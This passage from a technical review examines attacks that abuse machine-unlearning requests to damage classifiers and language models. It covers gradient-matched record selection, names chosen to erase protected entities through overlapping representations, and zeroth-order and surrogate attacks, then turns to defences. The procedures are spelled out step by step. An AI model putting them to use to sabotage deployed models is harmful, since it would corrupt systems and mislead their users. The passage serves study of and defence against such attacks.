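$$J(\theta') - J(\theta^*) \approx \eta \sum_i \omega_i \, \big\langle \nabla J(\theta^*),\, \nabla \ell(s_i, \theta^*) \big\rangle$$

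Each inner product is a score for one record. A positive score means that unlearning the record moves the parameters towards the attacker's goal. The attacker computes all the gradients at the target model's current parameters, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate the update or differentiate through it. For a request of $k$ records, the best choice under this approximation is the $k$ records with the highest scores.

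This is a simpler form of the gradient matching that Di and colleagues used to design planted images. Chen and colleagues use the same cosine similarity but don't divide by the gradients' lengths, which makes the search faster. Skipping the division can change which records the attacker picks. Suppose a model has two parameters and the attacker's goal lies in the direction $(1, 0)$. A record with gradient $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 1 and scores 1, while a record with gradient $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6 but scores 3. Deleting the second record moves the model three times as far towards the goal, but also four units sideways, which may disturb other answers.

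*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) used gradient matching to poison training data. For unlearning, gradient matching is only an approximation, because gradient ascent on a language model usually takes many steps and the scores go out of date as the parameters change.

### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues further trained two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on SST-2, a collection of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. The attacker targeted 20 examples that the model classified correctly. The owner then unlearned between 1% and 5% of the training records by gradient ascent. GPT-5-mini, another language model, judged whether the reasoning supported the wrong answer.

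Deleting the chosen genuine records worked better than deleting random ones at every request size, and larger requests worked better than smaller ones. In one comparison at 5%, where the attacker altered the records instead, optimised additions succeeded about three times as often as random additions of the same length to the same texts. This control, which Huang and colleagues' experiments on photographs lacked, shows that the optimisation matters, not just the presence of unfamiliar text.

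The task was fairly easy to subvert. There were only two labels, so a wrong answer was always the opposite one, and many reviews contain words that could support either. In one example, the attacked model justified a positive label by citing the word "superior" in the review. A convincing false explanation would be harder to produce for a mathematical proof or a medical diagnosis. There were 20 targets, so each one changes the success rate by five percentage points.

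Chen and colleagues tested the variant that spoils only the reasoning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using Star-1, a small dataset for safety training. They measured the damage with ROUGE-L recall, the share of a reference text's words that the model reproduces in the same order. With one unlearning method, the score for the reasoning fell by 40% when the request covered 2% of the data and by 70% when it covered 10%, while the final answers scored as well as before. But ROUGE-L also falls when a model gives the same valid argument in different words, so these numbers may overstate the damage to the reasoning.

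The researchers also attacked two ordinary language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, trained on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Here the attacker only tries to make the models' answers worse. One of the unlearning methods was RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in random directions. With RMU, Mistral-7B lost almost its entire score on the targeted questions when the attacker chose which records to delete, compared with about 38% of its score when the records were random.

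That comparison has two weaknesses. Random deletions also did a lot of damage, so RMU was already harming the model at those settings. The scores cover only the targeted questions, so the attack may have broken the model in general rather than just its answers to those questions. The owner also always used an approximate method, so the experiments don't show whether retraining without the chosen records would have done any harm.

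Chen and colleagues' claim that no earlier work had studied malicious unlearning requests against language models holds at most for reasoning models. Ren, Dai and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (2025), had already made small changes to the wording of a request, without access to the model's parameters, so that the updated model failed on ordinary prompts containing certain common words. On a Llama model, such prompts scored 0.160 after the attack, compared with 0.683 after an honest request. Prompts without those words scored no worse than after an honest request, so an owner could easily miss the damage. Song, Kim and colleagues, in *Refusal Is Not an Option* (USENIX Security 2025), found that unlearning requests can also weaken a language model's safety training.

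### Removing an entity by naming others

The attacker in Li and colleagues' paper submits only names. The provider would refuse to remove a protected entity, so the attacker asks it to remove permitted entities that the model represents similarly.

A language model turns each name into a list of numbers at every layer, and each layer has a limited number of dimensions. If a model represents more things than it has dimensions, some of the representations must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Changing how the model handles one entity can then change how it handles another.

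The attacker can't measure this overlap by taking the cosine similarity of the raw lists. In a language model, these vectors all lie in a narrow cone, so almost any two entities look alike. Li and colleagues first apply whitening, which rescales the vectors so that no direction dominates:

$$\tilde h = C^{-1/2} h$$

Here $h$ is an entity's vector at one layer and $C$ is the covariance matrix of all the entities' vectors at that layer. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, the first typically about 10 in size and the second about 1. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98 because the large first coordinate outweighs the difference in the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.

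### Why overlap should cause damage

The reason for measuring overlap this way comes from research on knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, analyse editing methods that treat part of a layer as a matrix $W$, which turns a key $k$ (representing a subject) into a value $v$ (what the model knows about it). To give the key $k_e$ a new value $v_e$, these methods make the change to $W$ that disturbs the other stored values least. The value of any other key $k_j$ still changes by

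$$p\,(v_e - W k_e), \qquad p = \frac{\langle \tilde k_e, \tilde k_j\rangle}{\langle \tilde k_e, \tilde k_e\rangle}$$

where the tildes mark whitened vectors. If the whitened vectors are at right angles, $p$ is 0 and the edit leaves the other fact alone. If $p$ is 1, the other fact changes by the full amount.

Hu and colleagues found an overlap $p$ above 0.95 between the Russian poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky in the first layer of four language models. Editing that layer to change one man's native language to French also changes the other's. The operating systems Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 overlapped just as strongly, even though they come from different companies. Larger models in the same family generally had less overlap.

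The formula is exact only for this type of edit. If an owner instead takes a gradient ascent step on the matrix $W$, the effect on another key depends on the inner product of the original vectors, not the whitened ones. Two vectors that point the same way after whitening also did so before it, so a near-perfect match should mean shared damage under either rule, but a weaker match may not. The attack is therefore plausible in theory, but only experiments can establish that whitened overlap predicts the damage from unlearning.

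### How the attacker picks the names

With the model's parameters, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Put each name into the same set of short prompts, run the model, and average the vectors for the name at each layer.
2. Whiten the vectors and compute the cosine between the protected entity and every permitted one, layer by layer.
3. Keep the permitted entities whose cosine reaches 0.9 in at least one layer.
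4. Count the layers in which it does, and drop entities with very low or very high counts.
5. Request the removal of those with the highest cosine.

The threshold of 0.9 is strict because whitened vectors of different entities are usually almost perpendicular. A match in only one or two layers may be a coincidence. An entity that matches in very many layers tends to overlap with almost everything, so removing it would damage the model broadly, while the attacker wants to harm only one entity.

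### What happened to the protected entities

Li and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They drew the permitted names from a pool of 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and the protected names from CounterFact (general facts), UMLS (medical terms) and SBIC (demographic groups). The provider used either gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO), a milder method that trains the model to avoid the answers it should forget.

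The researchers asked the model what each entity is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. Another language model marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the average fall in this score across the two unlearning methods. The last column shows the fall for requests that named the same number of random entities.

| Model and protected entities | Protected entities, attack | Unrelated entities, attack | Protected entities, random request |
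|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general facts | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Llama, medical terms | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Llama, demographic groups | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, general facts | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, medical terms | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, demographic groups | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.331 | 0.082 | 0.052 |

The protected entities scored between 0.83 and 0.93 before the attack. In the worst case, demographic groups on Llama lost more than half of their score. After the attack, Llama described Australia as a science-fiction film and a child as a piece of web software. The answers were often fluent, so a user who didn't know the subject could have believed them.

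For medical terms and demographic groups, scores fell more for the protected entities than for the entities the provider was asked to remove. With gradient ascent on Llama, for example, scores fell by 0.569 for demographic groups and by 0.405 for the requested entities. A provider that checked only the requested removal would see an ordinary, rather incomplete result.

The provider can't avoid harming protected entities by unlearning more gently. In a test on demographic groups, Li and colleagues varied the number of passes over the forget set. With one pass of gradient ascent, protected entities lost 0.066 and requested ones lost 0.033. With eight passes, protected entities lost 0.855 and requested ones lost 0.800. The losses rose together, so any setting that removed the requested entities also removed the protected ones.

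The attack requires only a few names for each protected entity. On Llama, one name lowered a demographic group's score by 0.117 on average, and sixteen lowered it by 0.417. On Qwen, names beyond the eighth made no difference. A larger pool of permitted names mainly gives the attacker more possible targets. The attacker found suitable matches for 273 medical terms in a pool of 10,000 names and for 1,069 in a pool of 100,000.

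The random requests show that the choice of names matters, but not exactly why. The researchers acknowledge that these requests match the attack in size but not in how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities. Random names are also more varied, so their updates may partly cancel each other out. A stronger control would use names that resemble each other but not the protected entity.

It is also unclear what the overlap represents. For 30 pairs of protected and requested entities, the average whitened cosine was 0.9996 when the model read only the names, but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions. Pairs involving unrelated entities averaged about 0.13 in questions. The near-perfect match may therefore partly reflect how the model handles a short name on its own, and much less what it knows about the entity. The paired names shared few letter sequences. Their meanings had an average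 similarity of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to interpret without the figure for random pairs.

Both papers also report attacks prepared on a surrogate model. Li and colleagues propose a way for the provider to repair the damage.

### An attack, or a defect that it exploits

Li and colleagues' request contains nothing false, the names in it are permitted, and the provider carries out the removal as intended. The researchers note that an honest user could cause the same harm by accident. The attack therefore seems to expose a defect in unlearning more than it creates one.

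Experiments without an attacker support this view. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) unlearned 100 sets of Wikipedia passages from the same two models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to 5.2 times its original value on the deleted passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on passages about different topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. NPO did far less damage, but the damage was again greatest on the deleted passages and smallest on different topics.

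*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning did more damage to retained examples whose internal representations were closer to those of the forget set. Requests that consist only of a name also damage related knowledge. In one test with NPO in *From Anchors to Supervision*, the score for facts about the people to be forgotten fell from 0.678 to 0.330, and the score for facts about related people fell from 0.690 to 0.404. Standard tests may miss such losses. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) found that models could do well on common benchmarks after unlearning and still have lost harmless knowledge.

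These are correlations, and related subjects might be damaged together for reasons other than shared representations. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the cause more directly. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, using a method that kept biology separate from other subjects to a different degree in each, and then unlearned biology from all six. With two of the three unlearning methods, the models with the most separation lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the model with the least, for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the difference was small and within the margin of error. This is good evidence that overlap causes some of the damage, although the training method may have changed other properties of the models, and separating a whole subject is not the same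 as separating two names.

Retraining would be the clearest test of whether the unlearning method is at fault. If the requested entities have nothing to do with the protected one, a model retrained without the texts about them should still answer questions about the protected entity correctly. Li and colleagues did not run this test, which would take a great deal of compute for models of this size. It is harder to tell whether Chen and colleagues' attack exposes a fault in the method, because the chosen records come from the same task as the targeted examples, and losing them could change an answer even under perfect retraining.

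The attacker's choice of names still made the damage to protected entities about six times as large as under random requests. Screening users for bad intentions would stop some of these requests, but not honest ones that happen to name the same entities. Honest requests are not random either. A company might ask to remove all its products at once, and their names may well overlap with each other and with a competitor's. Such a request could do considerably more damage than the random average suggests.

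## Attacks with less access, and what white-box access adds

Few outsiders can read the parameters of the model they want to damage. Some attackers estimate the gradient from trial runs of unlearning, others prepare their unlearning request on a surrogate model, and others alter their records using only the target model's predictions. Researchers call all these attacks "black-box", although they require very different kinds of access.

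### Estimating the gradient from trial runs

A white-box attacker finds the gradient of the post-unlearning retain loss $g(X)$ by differentiating through the owner's update. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only find out the value of $g$. This attacker draws a random change $\Delta$ to the forget set, scales it to length 1, and compares the losses on either side:

$$\nabla g(X) \approx \frac{g(X+\Delta) - g(X-\Delta)}{2}\,\Delta$$

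The fraction estimates how steeply the loss rises in the direction $\Delta$. Multiplying it by $\Delta$ gives a step along $\Delta$ if the loss rises in that direction, and against $\Delta$ if it falls. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use a function's values but not its derivatives.

For example, in the model that predicts $wx$, the exact gradient at an input of 1.1 was 0.033, and computing it required both $v$ and $M$. An attacker who knows neither can estimate the gradient by trying the inputs 1.11 and 1.09. Unlearning them gives retain losses of 0.001864 and 0.001203, and dividing the difference by 0.02, the distance between the inputs, gives 0.033 again.

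With photographs, a single random direction is much less useful. Ten CIFAR-10 images contain 30,720 pixel values, and in a space that large a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The cosine between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{30{,}720}$, or 1/175, so a short step raises the loss by about 1/175 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. With 100 images, the fraction falls to about 1/554.

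Huang and colleagues therefore combine the estimate with selection. On CIFAR-10, the attacker keeps up to three altered versions of the forget set and tries up to five random directions from each. After each round, the attacker keeps the versions with the highest retain loss. The attacker skips a direction if stepping either way along it fails to raise the retain loss above that of the current version. On ImageNet, so many directions failed this test that the researchers dropped the rule and averaged several estimates instead.

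### Why "black-box" is a generous label

Each value of $g$ is the loss on the retain set after unlearning. To obtain one, someone has to run the owner's unlearning method on a fresh copy of the target model, measure the loss and discard the copy. An attack of 1,000 steps with one version and one direction needs at least 2,000 of these trial runs. At the largest CIFAR-10 settings, with three versions, five directions and 5,000 steps, an attack needs at least 150,000.

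Huang and colleagues define their black-box attacker as someone who can query the model's loss on chosen examples without knowing its weights or architecture. But the algorithm needs the model's loss after the owner has unlearned the candidate request, which the attacker can't get by querying the current model.

An ordinary user couldn't get these values by submitting real requests. The owner would update the live model after each request, so the two losses in a pair would come from different starting models. The attacker would also have to submit thousands of requests to prepare a single one.

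Someone who can run the trials privately must have a working copy of the model, and can usually read its parameters too. An exception would be software that runs the model and its unlearning routine but keeps the parameters encrypted. A provider could also make such trials possible by letting users preview a deletion's effect before confirming it.

The method may be more useful to the model's owner. It doesn't differentiate through the unlearning, so an owner could use it to test unlearning methods that the white-box attack doesn't work on.

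### How much damage the estimate does

The table compares the two attacks when the owner uses plain gradient ascent. It gives the drop in retain-set accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an honest request of the same size.

| Data | Images unlearned | White-box, mean | Zeroth-order, mean | Zeroth-order, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 35.0 |
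| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 32.0 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 79.6 | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 94.8 | 55.8 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 56.0 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for the zeroth-order attack are in doubt because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives the largest drop as 89.6 points, not 42.1. The 89.6 figure probably refers to ten images, since the text's ImageNet figure, 80.3, matches the ten-image row.

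In the abstract published at ICLR 2025, Huang and colleagues still report that the attack reduced CIFAR-10 test accuracy to 8.5%. That is consistent with a drop of 89.6 points on the retain set, but not with the preprint's table, where the largest drop in test accuracy is 38 points, which would leave the model with about 50%. The published abstract supports the larger drop but doesn't explain the smaller one, so the conflict remains unresolved. Only the preprint's table gives means and results for each request size, and it is safest to treat its CIFAR-10 figures as a cautious estimate of what the attack can do.

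In the table, the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 weakens as the request grows, while the white-box attack stays about equally strong. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions, since zeroth-order methods are known to do worse when they have more values to adjust. This can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet photographs have far more pixels and the attack did more damage there. The ImageNet experiments also used a higher unlearning rate and averaged several gradient estimates, and either could have helped.

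The results on ImageNet also varied widely. The standard deviation across the five forget sets was 43 points with 20 images and 46 points with 50. Given the means, this suggests that about three of the five forget sets almost destroyed the model and the other two did little damage.

With ten ImageNet photographs, the attacker with less information caused a mean drop of 69 points, compared with 32 for the white-box attacker. More knowledge can't weaken the best attack available, since a white-box attacker could run the zeroth-order search too. The white-box search must therefore have missed damaging requests, perhaps because it got stuck in local optima that random steps can escape.

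The attack also takes longer without the gradient. On an A100 processor, 1,000 steps of the zeroth-order attack took about 550 seconds on CIFAR-10, nearly eight times as long as the white-box attack. On ImageNet they took between 945 and 2,200 seconds, only 17% to 37% longer than the white-box attack. These times assume that the attacker can run every trial without waiting for the owner.

### Preparing the request on another classifier

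In a surrogate attack, the attacker trains a model similar to the target, uses the white-box method to compute a harmful request for that model, and submits the same request to the target's owner. The attack needs no trial runs on the target.

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data and used it as a surrogate to attack the ResNet-18 from the unlearning competition. They didn't know how the organisers had trained the target, but the surrogate had the same architecture and training data. Requests to forget ten images lowered the target's retain accuracy by 48 points on average and 68 at most. The average drop was 29 points with 20 images, 12 with 50 and less than 4 with 100.

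Huang and colleagues don't explain why larger requests transfer so badly. Perhaps an altered image has a large gradient in both models, but the gradients point in partly different directions. With ten images, the average gradient may still be large enough to disrupt the target, even if its direction is partly wrong. With 100, the components in the wrong direction would mostly cancel out, leaving only what the two models' gradients have in common.

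The surrogate attack did more damage than the zeroth-order attack in the table with ten images, but less with 50 or 100. It is much easier to carry out, because the attacker needs only public knowledge of the architecture and similar training data. But the attacker can't tell in advance which request will work on the target, so the average drop of 48 points is a better guide to the threat than the maximum of 68.

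Qian and colleagues tried surrogates with different architectures. Their attacker submits "corrected" versions of 8% of the CIFAR-10 training images to cause particular misclassifications. The table gives the attack success rate for each pair of models.

| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-18 (%) | Target: VGG-16 (%) | Target: MobileNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 | 56 | 89 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 71 | 93 |
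| MobileNetV2 | 58 | 43 | 85 |

Matching the architecture mattered less than choosing a good surrogate. VGG-16 was the best surrogate for all three targets, beating ResNet-18 even when the target was ResNet-18. MobileNetV2 was the worst surrogate and the easiest target. Qian and colleagues suggest that it was less well trained than the others, and that changes designed on it were therefore less effective against a more robust network. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture might do best by training the strongest surrogate available.

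The white-box version of this attack on ResNet-18 succeeded in 76% to 87% of attempts, depending on the unlearning method, with 6% of the images corrected. Attacks using surrogate models succeeded in 58% to 84% of attempts against the same architecture. That isn't far below the white-box rate, but the surrogate attacker corrected more images, so the comparison understates the advantage of white-box access.

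These requests transferred well even though they covered about 4,000 images, whereas Huang and colleagues' requests hardly transferred at all with 100. The two attacks work differently. A correction gives the owner new images to train on, and features that resemble the target photograph may have a similar effect on many networks. Huang and colleagues' altered images do harm only through a single step of gradient ascent, which depends closely on the model's current parameters.

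### Surrogates for language models

Chen and colleagues gave their surrogate attacker less access. The target reasoning model had been trained on film reviews from SST-2, and the attacker prepared the unlearning request on a different model, using Twitter posts labelled by sentiment. The owner then used gradient ascent to unlearn the chosen posts, which were equal in number to 5% of the training data.

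The researchers report success rates only after dividing them by the highest rate in the comparison. A request prepared on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.94 against a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and one prepared on the smaller model scored 0.85 against the larger. A score of 0.94 means that about 85% of attempts succeeded if the highest rate was 90%, but only about 19% if it was 20%. The results show that changing the model made little difference to the attack, but we can't tell how often it worked without knowing the highest rate.

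A membership check would also reject the posts unlearned in the surrogate attack, even unaltered, because the target had never trained on them. A white-box attacker can pass this check by choosing genuine training records.

The attack by Li and colleagues keeps that advantage, because the attacker submits only the names of entities eligible for removal. A white-box attacker finds names that overlap with a protected entity by reading the target model's activations. Without that access, the attacker reads the activations of a related open model. Li and colleagues tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B, using the family's 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models as surrogates. The table shows how far the score for protected entities fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, with random names for comparison.

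| Protected entities and unlearning method | White-box | 14B surrogate | 3B surrogate | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, gradient ascent | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.132 | 0.043 |
| General facts, NPO | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Medical terms, gradient ascent | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| Medical terms, NPO | 0.358 | 0.288 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Demographic groups, gradient ascent | 0.276 | 0.243 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
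| Demographic groups, NPO | 0.273 | 0.232 | 0.112 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0.242 | 0.221 | 0.123 | 0.062 |

The larger surrogate achieved about nine tenths of the white-box damage on average and slightly exceeded it in two of the six tests, by 0.015 and 0.011. Those two results don't prove that the surrogate chose better names, because the owner's update may have removed its names more thoroughly. In all six tests, the names chosen with the 14B model had lower scores after unlearning than the names chosen with the target itself.

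Names chosen with the smaller surrogate did about half as much damage as names chosen with white-box access, and twice as much as random names. In the test on medical terms with NPO, terms chosen with the surrogate did barely more damage than random ones. The terms requested for unlearning still scored 0.743 afterward in that test, so the update may have been too weak to test the choice of terms properly.

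Li and colleagues used only surrogates from the same model family as the target. They argue that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would make the attack a realistic threat to a closed model whose developer has also released an open one. Their results don't show whether a model from another developer would work as a surrogate.

### Wrong guesses about the method and the images

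An attacker may also be wrong about how the owner unlearns. In Huang and colleagues' attack, preparing the request for the wrong variant of gradient ascent barely reduced the damage. When the owner used the KL-divergence term, requests prepared for the other two variants did slightly more damage than requests prepared for the right one.

A wrong guess about the learning rate could matter much more. In the model that predicts $wx$, two attack steps produced the input 1.906, and unlearning it at a rate of 0.5 raised the retain loss to 0.373. If the owner used a rate of 0.05, the same request would raise the loss to only 0.0037, because the parameter would move a tenth as far and the loss grows with the square of that distance. Huang and colleagues kept the rate the same for all three variants, so their tests don't cover this mistake.

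The attacker doesn't need to start from real training images. Huang and colleagues also started the zeroth-order attack on the CIFAR-10 model from photographs in CIFAR-100, a different dataset, and from random pixels. With ten images, the CIFAR-100 photographs lowered retain accuracy by 31 points and the random pixels lowered it by 67. With 100 images, the drops were 9 and 21 points.

Random pixels did more damage than real training photographs, for which the same attack's largest drop in the table was 42 points. This may be because the model already fits its training photographs well, so their gradients start small. Random pixels with an arbitrary label probably have a high loss and a large gradient before the attacker changes anything, so some of the damage may not come from the optimisation. To measure that part, the researchers would have to unlearn the random pixels without running the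 attack, and they don't report such a test. An owner who looked at the images would immediately see that they were noise.

### Over-unlearning with predictions alone

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker whose access is closer to an ordinary customer's. A developer trains a classifier and hands it to a company that runs it as an online service. The company has a test set but no training data, so people who contributed data must upload the records they want unlearned. The attacker, one of these contributors, can send the service a photograph and receive the probability of each class, but does not know the model's parameters or architecture.

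The attacker aims for over-unlearning, in which the model loses more than it should from unlearning the requested records. Hu and colleagues count an attack as over-unlearning if accuracy on the records' class is lower after the company unlearns altered versions of the records than after it unlearns the originals.

In the simplest version, the attacker blends each photograph with one from another class, so that unlearning an aeroplane also removes some of what the model learned about cats. This attack worked poorly. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, each blended equally with a cat, accuracy on cats fell 8.1 points more than after an honest request, and with 400 it fell 1.4 points more. Blending had no measurable effect on CIFAR-100 or on STL-10, a smaller set of higher-resolution photographs.

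The more effective version pushes each photograph towards the model's decision boundary, where the model can barely choose between two classes. The attacker uses a standard evasion attack to find a small change that would make the model switch labels. The gradient for this attack comes from queries. For a small number $h$ and pixel value $j$, the attacker estimates

$$\frac{f(x+\delta+h e_j) - f(x+\delta)}{h}$$

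Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ is the change so far, and $e_j$ changes only pixel value $j$. The function $f$ measures how far the log-probability of the wrong class is below the highest log-probability among the other classes. This is also a zeroth-order estimate, but $f$ depends only on the current model's predictions, so the attacker doesn't need a trial run of unlearning.

The attacker can submit either the last version of the photograph before the label switches (Pushing-I) or the first version after the switch (Pushing-II). Both look much like the original to a person.

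Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to photographs near the boundary carrying more information. The gradient provides a more concrete explanation. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct label's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. The derivative is −0.01 for a photograph the model classifies with 99% confidence and −0.5 for one at 50%, fifty times as large. Pushing a photograph towards the boundary can therefore make the owner's update much larger, but unlike the white-box attack, it doesn't aim the update at the retained data.

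In the main experiments, the company used Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update and replaced the unlearned photographs with images of random noise. The table gives the test accuracy of a VGG network across all classes.

| Data | Images unlearned | Before (%) | Originals (%) | Pushing-I (%) | Pushing-II (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
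| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| STL-10 | 200 | 56.6 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

Most of the damage on CIFAR-10 was to the class that the attacker's photographs came from. The model recognised 81.7% of test aeroplanes after the company unlearned 400 original aeroplane photographs, but only about 29.5% after it unlearned 400 pushed ones. Aeroplanes make up a tenth of the test set, so this drop accounts for about five of the six points lost overall. With 2,000 pushed photographs, accuracy on aeroplanes fell to around 2%, and accuracy on the other classes fell by about six points on average.

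The effect on CIFAR-100 is small partly because each class makes up 1% of the test set, so losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The difference between the two kinds of pushing on STL-10 is harder to explain, because they gave nearly the same results on the other datasets.

The attacker can also influence which mistakes the model makes. Before any unlearning, the model classified 878 test images of aeroplanes correctly. When the researchers pushed 2,000 training images of aeroplanes towards the class "cat", the updated model labelled 378 of the 878 test images as cats with Pushing-I and 247 with Pushing-II. After an honest request, it labelled five as cats.

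The attack was weaker on a ResNet, where 400 photographs lowered overall accuracy by 2.5 points with Pushing-I and 1.1 with Pushing-II, compared with almost six on VGG. It also needs far larger requests than the white-box attack, which can ruin a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten images. But the two attacks were tested on different networks and unlearning methods, so the difference in request size can't be attributed to parameter access alone.

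### What the parameters are worth

The next table lists what each attacker needs and how much damage the attack does. For Huang and colleagues' attacks, the damage is the range of mean drops in CIFAR-10 retain accuracy across requests to forget 10 to 100 images.

| Attack | Access used | Damage | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Huang and colleagues | Parameters, unlearning method, retained data | 91 to 93 points | High on CIFAR-10, uneven for small ImageNet requests | About 72 seconds for 1,000 steps |
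| Zeroth-order, Huang and colleagues | Retain loss after each trial unlearning | 12 to 39 points, with conflicting figures | Falls as requests grow, erratic on ImageNet | About 550 seconds and at least 2,000 trial runs |
| Surrogate, Huang and colleagues | Same architecture and training data | 4 to 48 points | Almost fails with 100 images | Training one classifier |
| Surrogate, Qian and colleagues | Training data, right to correct 8% of it | Chosen errors in 43% to 93% of attempts | Depends on the pair of models | Training one classifier |
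| Surrogate, Chen and colleagues | Similar data and another reasoning model | Absolute rate not reported | Little loss between different models | Fine-tuning one language model |
| Surrogate, Li and colleagues | Open model from the same family | Score falls by 0.12 or 0.22 on average | Better with the larger surrogate | Running names through the surrogate |
| Pushing, Hu and colleagues | Class probabilities | 6 to 12 points of CIFAR-10 test accuracy, mostly in one class | Varies with the data and network | Many queries, and 400 to 2,000 altered images |

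Tasks and measures differ so much between papers that only comparisons within one paper isolate the value of access to the parameters. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, this access greatly increased the damage. With 100 images, a white-box attacker lowered accuracy by 92 points on average, while an attacker using a surrogate model lowered it by less than 4. With ten images, the surrogate attacker did about half as much damage as the white-box attacker.

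A white-box attacker can also test requests privately and discard those that fail. A surrogate attacker learns whether a request worked only after the owner has updated the model, and several failed requests might attract attention.

Access to the parameters helps an attacker much less when the attack exploits something that similar models share. In Li and colleagues' attack, choosing names on the 14B surrogate reduced the damage by only about a tenth. Marchant and colleagues' attack, which plants records to make deletion slower, worked almost as well without the parameters. Keeping the parameters secret would therefore make it much harder to ruin a classifier with a single large request, but would do little to stop attacks like these two.

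## Checking requests and repairing the damage

A provider that unlearns data on request can check the request when it arrives, control which records enter the update, and test or repair the model afterwards. Researchers have proposed defences for each stage, but most tested a defence only against their own attack, and few considered an attacker who plans around the defence.

### Who is asking, and for which record

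The checks that take the least work don't involve the model. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between checking who the requester is and what they may ask to remove, and testing the updated model for harm that a permitted change can still cause.

*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) examines a server that does not check the client requesting a deletion. In federated learning, several clients train a shared model without pooling their records. Each client in this system sends the server numerical summaries of its data, and the server removes them on request. The result matches retraining without the deleted data only if those data belong to that client and are still in the model. The attacker sends the server made-up summaries to learn about another client's data. Ownership checks would stop invented requests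 and unauthorised repeats, but an attacker could still learn from valid additions. To limit that, the server would have to publish updates less often, answer in batches, release only part of the classifier or add noise.

An attacker can also damage the model by repeating a deletion request. In the one-parameter model, deleting the 9 a second time moves $\theta$ from 3, the value retraining would give, to 0. Both requests name a genuine record, so a provider that checks them only against the original training set would accept both. To reject the second, it has to remove each record from the list it checks against after unlearning it.

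Checking requests also protects honest users. Kim and colleagues point out that forget sets often fail to match what a model has memorised, even when no one intends harm. In their experiment, a membership check would have removed the unseen facts that caused the extra damage.

### Comparing the request with the training data

A provider that can't keep its training data can still store a short fingerprint of each record and reject any submitted record whose fingerprint is further than some threshold from the nearest stored one. Huang and colleagues tested this with a forget set of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. They tried four perceptual hashes, which turn an image into a short code that changes little when the image changes little. They also tried LPIPS, which compares images by features that a neural network extracts from them. For providers that still have the images, they tested the plain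 distance between pixel values.

The threshold has to allow small differences, because an honest user's copy of a photograph may not exactly match the one in the training data. To imitate such users, Huang and colleagues resaved the original images as JPEGs at various quality settings. JPEG compression can discard some detail even at the highest setting.

Each check's score is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of malicious images the check rejects against the share of honest images it wrongly rejects, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious image is farther from the stored data than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

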